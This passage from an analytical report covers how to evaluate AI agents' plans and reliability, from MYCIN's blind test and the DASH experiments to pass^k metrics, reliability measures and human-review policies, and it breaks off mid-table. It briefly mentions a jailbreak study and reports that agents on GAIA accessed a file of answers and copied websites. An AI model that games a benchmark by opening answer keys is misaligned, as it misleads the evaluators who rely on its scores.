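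An office must write down the preconditions before it can use a validator, and its software may not supply them. The payment tool in Mohammadi's simulated support desk doesn't require an eligibility check, so a validator that checked only the tool's own conditions would approve a plan that skipped this step. Someone has to add "eligibility confirmed" as a precondition of paying. This is worth doing for payments, but no precondition can guarantee a tactful reply.

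### How people explain that one plan is better

Krarup and colleagues used the delivery problem to study how people explain differences in plan quality. They recruited 20 people online and gave each four planning problems with the best plan for each problem. They then added a constraint, such as having to use the unrefrigerated truck, and asked the participants to explain why it made the plan worse or left the problem with no solution.

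The researchers tested each explanation by removing whatever the participant had blamed. If the constrained and unconstrained problems then had equally good plans, the participant had found a cause. In the delivery problem, if the meat never spoiled, the unrefrigerated truck could also visit the grocer first and the 10-minute difference would disappear, so spoilage is a cause. The explanation "It has to take a longer route" describes the difference but doesn't give its cause.

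Of the 160 explanations, 94% cited something that the researchers could remove in this way, and 123 gave a cause instead of only a description. But the individual factors were less reliable. Of the 265 that participants cited, 159 accounted for the whole difference, 58 for part of it and 48 for none. In a satellite problem, for example, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things.

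All participants knew in advance which plan was worse, so the study does not show that people can tell good plans from bad ones. Even so, 18% of the factors they cited were irrelevant. In a pilot, a reviewer who rejects an agent's plan should therefore give a reason, which evaluators can test in the same way, by dropping the condition the reviewer cited and planning again.

### Rubrics of yes-or-no requirements

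Most office plans are worded too loosely for a validator to check, and so are research plans. A grader can instead use a rubric, which lists requirements that any good plan should meet, and mark each one as met or not. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics because two sound plans for the same research idea may use different data or measures.

The evaluation used 200 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, none of them public before the tested models' training data ended. A language model extracted each paper's central idea and the plan the researchers seemed to have followed, then turned that plan into yes-or-no questions in five sections: introduction, literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. The tested models received only the idea. A plan's score is the share of questions answered "yes" in each section, averaged over the five sections.

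One idea concerned whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, produce useful answers. GPT-5's plan met the rubric's criterion of defining a measure of usefulness after a successful jailbreak, because it proposed measuring accuracy among the answers that were not refusals. It failed another criterion because it did not analyse how task difficulty affects the loss of usefulness.

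People agree more easily on small, specific questions than on overall quality. When two people independently graded 30 plans, they agreed on 88.4% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.768. Eight researchers also reviewed the rubrics and rated the coverage of each section at least 4 out of 5 on average.

The weakness of this method is that its questions come from a plan people had already carried out. A plan that left out task difficulty for a good reason would lose the point anyway, so the rubric still partly rewards agreement with people, which it was meant to avoid. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by asking about broad design choices, but they cannot remove it.

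A refund desk has a written policy, which the manager could turn into a list of requirements before seeing any plans. One requirement might be checking that a refund is due before paying it. The same list then applies to the employee's plan and the agent's. If the manager simply averaged the answers, a plan that met nine of ten requirements would score 90%, even if it missed the eligibility check. Some requirements therefore have to be mandatory, so that a plan fails if it misses one.

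### The blind test of MYCIN

Where no policy settles what a good plan is, evaluators need expert judgement, and the experts should not know who wrote the plan. MYCIN's history shows why. Stanford researchers built the program in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In an early study, five of Stanford's infectious disease doctors reviewed its advice on 15 cases and gave it an approval rating of just under 75%. The developers, who wanted 90% before letting doctors use the program, improved it and recruited ten reviewers, half of them from outside Stanford, but the rating was again about 75%.

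The reviewers in both studies knew that they were judging a computer, and they seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. One objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The developers also did not know how the reviewers would have rated a human specialist.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten varied and difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The people could consult any books and had no time limit. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

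Eight specialists from other institutions received the prescriptions in random order and a standard format. They did not know who the prescribers were, or that one of them was a program. Each specialist first wrote their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The "acceptable alternative" rating gives full credit to a treatment that the specialist would not have chosen, which a measure of agreement would not do.

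| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most specialists, out of 10 | Cases in which a treatable infection was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

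The 65% score was higher than the faculty's average of 55.5%, although on its own it looks worse than the 75% that had disappointed the developers. Nobody could have made this comparison without rating the faculty in the same way. The specialists often disagreed about what was acceptable, so 90% was probably never achievable.

MYCIN did about as well as Stanford's best specialists. The top faculty member received only two fewer acceptable ratings out of 80, which is too small a difference to show that MYCIN did better. In a later analysis, the developers added the outside specialists' own recommendations as entries, each judged by the other specialists. These scored 69.9% on average, and half of the specialists scored higher than MYCIN. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases, only ten, as the main limitation. Adding more would have been impractical because each specialist already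 had 100 prescriptions to rate.

The last column of the table uses a different standard, whether the drugs would have worked against the infection that laboratory tests eventually found. The patients' own doctors met this standard in all ten cases. In eight cases, though, they prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Like the longer delivery route, these treatments met the goal but used more than necessary. A doctor may reasonably prescribe extra drugs early on, since the doctor can stop a drug later but can't undo a week without the right one.

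Researchers still use this design. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* (2026), a study from Lima, doctors agreed with an AI system's choice of antibiotic in about half the evaluations. When they disagreed, a blinded outside panel usually preferred the system's choice. That result covers only the disagreements, so it does not show that the system was better overall.

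### Judging a plan by what was known at the time

Blinding hides who wrote a plan, but a judge who knows how the case ended may still be unfair, because patients sometimes die after the best available care or recover after the wrong drug. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a patient whose treatment covers the four most likely bacteria, but who turns out to have a rare fifth one that no expert expected. That treatment is hard to call a mistake.

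Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, apply this principle to AI agents. Their Goal-Plan-Action framework, developed mainly at the software company Snowflake, uses a separate LLM judge (a language model that grades the agent's work) for each aspect of performance. The plan-quality judge grades the plan based only on the context and tools the agent had when writing it. Its instructions forbid any mention of what the agent did next: "You are judging the strategy, not the outcome."

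The judge scores plans from 0 to 3. For a 3, each step must be necessary, feasible with the tools provided, and detailed enough to follow. Typical flaws are relying on a tool that doesn't exist or searching for information that was already in the request. If the agent revises its plan, the judge may look at the error that prompted the revision and considers whether the new plan deals with it. In one run, the agent's revised plan was identical to the original, although the first two steps had already failed.

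The framework has a dedicated judge for whether the agent did what it had planned (plan adherence) and treats whether the user got what they wanted (goal fulfilment) as a separate question. Three cases at the refund desk show why it helps to distinguish them.

| What happened | Plan | Adherence | Goal | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan includes the eligibility check, but the payment system breaks down | Good | Good | Missed | The payment system |
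| The plan includes the check, the agent skips it, and the refund happens to be due | Good | Poor | Met | How the agent carries out its plans |
| The plan leaves out the check, the agent follows it, and the refund happens to be due | Poor | Good | Met | How the agent plans |

If a pilot recorded only outcomes, the agent would fail in the first case, where it did nothing wrong, and pass in the other two. The second case is especially worrying if the organisation intends to have people approve the agent's plans before it acts, because what happens differs from the plan they approved.

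Jia and colleagues tested their judges on recordings of a research agent in which experts had marked the errors. Of the 281 errors in the test half, only 14 concerned plan quality, while 65 concerned plan adherence and 128 concerned tool use, with some errors counted in more than one category. An evaluator who read only the plans would therefore have missed the great majority of the errors, at least for this agent.

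They also found that plan quality overlapped least with the other measures, and concluded that it captures something distinct. But there were so few planning errors that the overlap was bound to be small. The plan-quality judge was also the least consistent of the six when it graded the same run repeatedly. Two of the three agents in the study did not show an explicit plan, so the judge had nothing to grade for them. A pilot can measure plan quality only if the agent is made to write its plan down.

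### Five measures of a trajectory

Since so many errors occur after planning, some researchers also grade the path an agent takes. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, propose five measures for this. To test them, they worked through WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, and recorded every step they took. They completed 794 tasks, which gave them a human trajectory for each.

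They then ran two agents on the benchmark, one that chose a single step at a time and one that wrote a full plan before starting. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Measure | What it counts | Step-by-step agent | Plan-first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | Human steps that the agent also completed | 82% | 58% |
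| Recovery | Departures from the human path after which the agent rejoined it | 36% | 31% |
| Element accuracy | Steps on which the agent did what it had said it would do | 82% | 89% |
| Repetitiveness | Actions that did not repeat the previous one | 79% | 81% |
| Partial success | Required items in the final answer, for tasks with several | 22% | 12% |

The plan-first agent was better at following its stated plans, but those plans were often wrong. One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The agent's plan left out the step of selecting walking as the mode of travel. A person sees on the page that the map is set to another mode and changes it, but the agent had to write its plan before exploring the page.

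Step success and recovery measure agreement, since they compare the agent with the path that Shahnovsky and Dror happened to take. An agent that found a shorter route would lose points on step success, and each shortcut would count as a deviation in the recovery measure. The other three measures don't need a human path. Counting steps doesn't need one either, and the step count may be the most informative figure in the study. The people needed 7.9 steps on average, the step-by-step agent 15.0 and the plan-first agent 20.2.

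The study cannot establish which of these measures predicts success, because its success rates are inconsistent. Shahnovsky and Dror give overall rates of 38.4% for the step-by-step agent and 36.3% for the plan-first agent, but in their breakdown by type of website, neither agent succeeds on more than 13% of tasks for any type. An overall rate cannot be higher than every rate that goes into it, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

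### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has reported a much wider gap between machine and human plans than the MYCIN study did. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software companies quickly built planning tools and tried them alongside military staff.

In DASH 2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software tools for matching weapons to targets. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

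Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the software's plans were viable (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. He expected that people would have to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future.

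Both accounts can be true, because "on par" depends on how good the human plans were, and the official article gives no figure for that. It does report that a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's validity from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and the large number of plans would be of little use to a commander unless someone could pick out the ones that would work.

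DASH 3, in September 2025, set the harder task of writing whole courses of action. The scenarios included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force judged 97% of the best system's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the options people produced. The systems took less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes.

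That comparison is between the best system and typical people, so the software's win is less decisive than it looks. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how the other systems or the best human team scored. Picking the top scorer after the event makes any group look good. In the MYCIN study, for example, the best faculty member scored 20 percentage points higher than the worst.

The conditions also favoured the software, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under pressure and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but had to plan across several domains, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about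 20 pages, but people tended to forget or misremember it under stress. The company whose software scored 97% had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that the software could use them. The result compares a well-prepared system with people working under pressure and outside their training, which may be a fair picture of a crisis but not of staff doing work they know.

The published accounts omit much of what a reader needs to weigh the scores. They attribute the evaluation to the Air Force but don't name the judges, give their criteria, or state whether they knew which plans came from software. The accounts also omit the number of plans, so a score of 97% could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues published all of these details for MYCIN in 1979.

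Proposing several plans can also make a team's chance of having a usable one higher than its viability rate. If a human team proposes three plans, as staff did in DASH 2, and each independently has a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. The real figure would be lower if the team repeated the same mistake in all three plans, and the team would still have to recognise the good one. Even so, the gap in the chance of having a usable plan could be much smaller than the gap between 97% and 48%.

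The experiment was also a weak test for the type of error that Claude had described. The simulation did not fully include weather, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, but Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. Ohlund also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that the military can execute.

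These gaps make 97% a poor estimate of how the software would perform in service. The human figure is still a problem for judging such software by its agreement with people. If 48% is even roughly right, a system that copied the participants perfectly would have scored 100% on agreement, but more than half of its plans would have been unusable.

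## The case for reliability over average performance

The refund agent from the earlier example agreed with the employee on 172 of 200 requests, or 86%, but it decided each request only once. It might disagree on the same 28 requests every time, or it might have a 14% chance of disagreeing on any request. A manager can work around a fixed set of failures by finding out what they have in common and sending similar requests to an employee. This doesn't work for random failures, because they could happen on any request. An average score for plan quality also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are fixed or random.

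In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue that the gap between average performance and reliability matters more when people check less of an agent's work. They consider an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest potentially useful as an assistant, because its user reviews each suggestion, but unacceptable when its output is the final action. Before granting an agent autonomy, an organisation would want to know whether it would act the same way tomorrow or if a customer worded the request differently, and whether it can flag when it is likely to fail.

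### Success every time and success at least once

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated attempts at a task. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts, and pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, then

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass^k falls as k grows, while pass@k rises. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code, test them and keep one that works. A customer with a damaged kettle gets only one decision, so pass^k is the better guide to how a refund agent would treat a series of customers with the same request.

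Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators run the task n times and count the successes, c. They then estimate pass^k as

C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 210 ways to choose four runs, and 70 of them avoid both failures, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. Pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the runs include at least six successes.

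Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, use this example and read the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too pessimistic if the agent's true success rate is 80%, which would give 0.8^8, or about 17%. The formula is correct on average, but for a single task it jumps between extremes:

| Successes in 10 runs | Estimate of pass^8 | How often an agent with a true rate of 80% gets this result |
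|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |

None of these estimates is especially close to 17% except the one for nine successes, yet their weighted average is 17%. Evaluators therefore have to average the estimate over many tasks, so that the high and low ones balance out. (How many they need is a question for the later section on evidence.)

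The simpler method, raising the agent's average success rate to the power k, gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty. The two agents below both succeed 80% of the time.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance of success on every task | 80% | Over 99.9% | 17% |

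Average performance doesn't distinguish these agents, and pass@8 ranks them in the wrong order for an organisation that wants to leave one unattended. With the agent in the top row, employees could do the 20 tasks it always fails and leave the rest to it.

Real agents have shown gaps of this kind. In 2024, Sierra, the company behind the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, reported that agents built on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and on only about 25% when they had to complete the same task eight times out of eight. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a more recent test of 18 models on routine business tasks, ranked GPT-5.5 first with a pass^5 of 52%. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding problems. The 52% doesn't separate tasks the model never solved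 from those it solved only sometimes.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2 sixteen times on each combination of a task and a simulated customer. The agent completed payments and bank withdrawals every time. When it had to check whether a customer was eligible for a refund, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs, depending on the customer's personality. Those success rates are close, but the estimate of pass^8, the probability that eight runs all succeed, is 50% for 15 successes and 23% for 14. Because one additional failure more than halves the estimate, the difference between two such customers is weak evidence that the agent is less reliable with one of them.

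### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries assess their systems, and found that consistency, robustness, predictability and safety were recurring concerns. They defined twelve measures for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

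| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Sequence of actions | 1 minus the average of d/L, where d is the edit distance between two runs and L the length of the longer one |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the variation in cost, time and so on, relative to the mean |
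| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools break down, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | Share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
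| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, on tasks that had one |

The robustness ratios cannot exceed 1. To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and weight the gaps by group size.

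Two runs of the refund agent show how the measures of consistency differ. In one, the agent looks up the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, pays the refund and replies. The other run swaps the first two steps. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix of actions scores 1. The edit distance is 2 out of 5 steps, so the sequence scores 0.6. If both refunds are correct, the outcome also scores 1.

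Outcome consistency gives a perfect 1 to an agent that always fails. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, a set of general research and office questions, the least accurate of 15 agents answered 12.9% correctly. It still tied for the highest outcome consistency score, 0.84, with three agents that answered between 68.5% and 79.2% correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this because they want to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents can be equally accurate while one fails on the same tasks every run, which lets its developers find and fix the problems, and the other fails on different tasks each run. Including accuracy in the reliability score would hide that difference.

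Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used for predictability. The researchers leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Their safety score has some of the same weakness, because it multiplies how often violations occur by how severe they are. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, although it broke a rule in 6.4% of cases. A refund desk would want to see that violation rate, since the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

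The formula for outcome consistency has changed since the February 2026 preprint. The original formula gave a score of 0 to any task where the runs did not all succeed or all fail, an error that four readers reported. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs now scores 0.36, so the consistency figures in the preprint are too low. The corrected formula gives slightly inflated scores when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent that has a 50% chance of success on each run scores 0.2 on average.

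### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy.

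Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every instruction, changed date formats and data field names, and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The ICML 2026 version of the paper added newer models, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the pattern held. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest model in the tracker is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so these results don't cover the stronger models that followed.

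The tracker's pages for Google's models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 allow a closer look at some of the changes.

| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
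| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.89 |

"Only slightly" seems to understate some of these gains. Overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 for the weakest of the 15 agents, which completed 16.7% of tasks, to 0.87 for the best, so a rise of 0.10 is more than half the range. On τ-bench, the Flash models' shortfall from perfect reliability halved, from 0.28 to 0.14, and their failure rate fell by about the same proportion. "Only slightly" fits the Pro models on GAIA better, because their failures halved but their shortfall from perfect reliability fell by less than a fifth.

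The remaining inconsistency is still large for an unattended agent. With five runs, a task with mixed outcomes scores 0.64 to 0.96 below the maximum on outcome consistency. GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 on τ-bench therefore means that it had both successes and failures on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tasks.

Agents also repeated their mix of actions more consistently than the order of those actions, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

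### Rewording the request

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed at random, but only two did when the instructions were reworded. The reworded instructions imitated real typing, with abbreviations, missing capitals and an occasional "pls". Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy with these instructions, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%.

The comparison overstates how well the agents handle faults, because the faults were mild. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, but a failed call could recover on any of three retries, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, only about 2% of calls failed permanently. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a small part of what can go wrong in a real system.

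Rewording did less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 kept all of it. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slightly different reading of the request still leads to the same ones. On GAIA, a different reading can start a different web search, and every later step depends on that search. A refund desk is more like the airline, so rewording may do less harm there too.

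Some of the measured harm may come from rewordings that changed the meaning of the request. In one published example, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me", three in total, and an agent could reasonably treat the two requests differently. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, but a company that rewords its own test requests should still have a person compare the versions.

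The score can also miss some of the harm, because it is a ratio of two averages. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its prompt robustness is a perfect 1, although 20 customers would get a different result. A pilot should count the individual decisions that change. (Rewording is the simplest way in which users vary. Changes of personality, and of the goal itself, come later.)

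### Knowing when it is likely to fail

An unreliable agent would be much safer if it could tell which cases it was about to get wrong. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, contrary to the airline's policy, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues note that the chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty and had no way to refer the question to someone who knew the answer. They argue that testing its calibration would have exposed this weakness, which is plausible, but nobody ran that test.

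Calibration and discrimination measure different parts of this ability. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds, gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, because its confidence doesn't help find the 20 mistakes. Another agent might report 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is poor, but its discrimination is a perfect 1, and a manager who sent every case below 55% to an employee would catch all the mistakes.

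Discrimination is therefore more useful than calibration for deciding which cases to automate, but it has improved less. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. At 0.57, sending the agent's least confident cases to an employee would catch only slightly more errors than sending random cases. On τ-bench, however, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

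Even the gains in calibration may partly reflect gains in accuracy. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.70 for calibration if it succeeded 60.3% of the time, as GPT-5.2 did on τ-bench. With GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5%, it would score 0.90 without being any better at judging itself. The models' actual scores were close to these, at 0.73 and 0.89. GPT-5.5's better discrimination suggests that it did learn something about its own limits. But an overconfident agent can become well calibrated just by succeeding more often, so calibration is not as separate from accuracy as it is meant to be in the framework.

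The researchers asked the agent how confident it was after it had finished. They chose this method because companies that rent a model usually can't inspect its internal workings but can always ask it a question. If the agent were issuing refunds, its answer would come after the money had been sent. A pilot would have to ask before the payment step, and the results might differ.

### Whether reliability needs its own score

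A more accurate agent can be less consistent. In Rabanser and colleagues' GAIA results, one agent with 62.8% accuracy scored 0.60 for outcome consistency, while another with 54.7% accuracy scored 0.76. The most direct objection is that reliability will follow from capability, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this applies only to perfect agents, and that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

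The objection becomes stronger as agents improve, at least for simple work. Agarwal and colleagues' agent completed every payment and withdrawal in 16 runs, so on those tasks pass^k gave no information beyond the average. However, an agent needs a success rate of about 98.7% on a task before its pass^8 reaches 90%. An average of 95% looks close to perfect, but it gives a pass^8 of only 66%.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that knows several routes to a solution may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out the measures that don't suit the job. When handling a refund, an agent can look up the customer and the order in either sequence, but it must check eligibility before it pays. A low sequence consistency score doesn't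 show whether the agent varied the order of the lookups or paid before checking eligibility. A validator can detect the second problem if it treats the eligibility check as a precondition of payment.

The researchers also acknowledge limits to the experiments. Where they could, they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied between runs because of tiny rounding differences and changing server loads, and companies that use a higher temperature may see more variation. The reasoning models didn't offer this setting and ran on their defaults, which makes comparisons with the other models less fair.

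Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work agents do, and the researchers used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. They plan to test others. Agents could also find the answers to GAIA. A file they could access contained them, and many agents went straight to websites that had copies. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the latest results. A company that tests an agent on past cases should also check that the agent can't open the records of how employees decided them.

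Reliability engineers would ask for more than these twelve scores. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence from that exact system. They would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and justifiably handing a case to a person as a success. Rabanser and colleagues agree that agents will eventually need such definitions, but think it is too early to write them for agents that may encounter any website or instruction.

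A refund desk is in an easier position because its manager can define failure as a payment that breaks the policy or a refusal of a valid claim, and can list the kinds of request the agent will receive. Evidence of the agent's reliability is valid only while the system stays the same, so Pan and colleagues would have the company document every change to the model, prompt, policy or tools, and retest whatever that change affects.

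## The case for testing the agent together with its human reviewers

Whether a refund agent that decides 90% of requests correctly is safe to deploy can depend on the oversight policy, the rule for which of the agent's actions a person must review or approve. Without any review, one customer in ten gets a wrong answer, but hardly any mistakes reach customers if an employee checks the right tenth of the decisions. Agreement, plan quality and reliability measure only the agent, so they would be the same in both deployments.

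Separate scores for the agent and the employees would not show how well they work together either, so a company that wants to know this has to test them together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Agents also differ in when they hand a case over. In theory, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − r/w, where r is the cost of a review and w is the cost of a mistake. With a $4 review and a $40 mistake, that threshold is 90%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models recorded decisions such as loan approvals, told them how accurate a simple prediction was for cases of that kind, and asked whether they would act on their own answer or escalate. GPT-5 mini began to act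 more often than it escalated at an accuracy of 53%, and GPT-5 nano only at 91%. Neither the size of a model nor its family predicted this point. A company that swapped one model for another could therefore change its employees' workload without changing any rule.

### Choosing an oversight policy and testing it

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, have turned this view into a procedure called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It has five steps:

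1. **Define success for one workflow.** At a refund desk, success might mean the right decision plus an eligibility check before any payment.
2. **Run the agent on representative cases.** For each case, evaluators record whether the agent succeeded and any signal that would be available at the time, such as its stated confidence.
3. **Choose the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target.** Evaluators use only part of the cases for this. A simple policy accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Because the agent has already finished, evaluators can try every threshold on the saved runs.
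4. **Freeze the policy.**
5. **Test it on the remaining cases.** The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, evaluators may not adjust it and try again on the same cases.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) illustrates why the last two steps matter. Its fraud-investigation agent judged 39 of 60 cases correctly. After looking at the agent's mistakes, the researchers wrote an escalation rule that would have sent two cases to a person, both of which the agent had misjudged. They rightly call the rule exploratory, because they fitted it to cases they had already examined.

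In step 3, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h,

where c is the share of cases that nobody reviews, a is the share of those that the agent gets right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Two hypothetical refund agents show why accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. Each decides 100 requests, and employees get 90% of the reviewed cases right.

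| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 80 | 80 |
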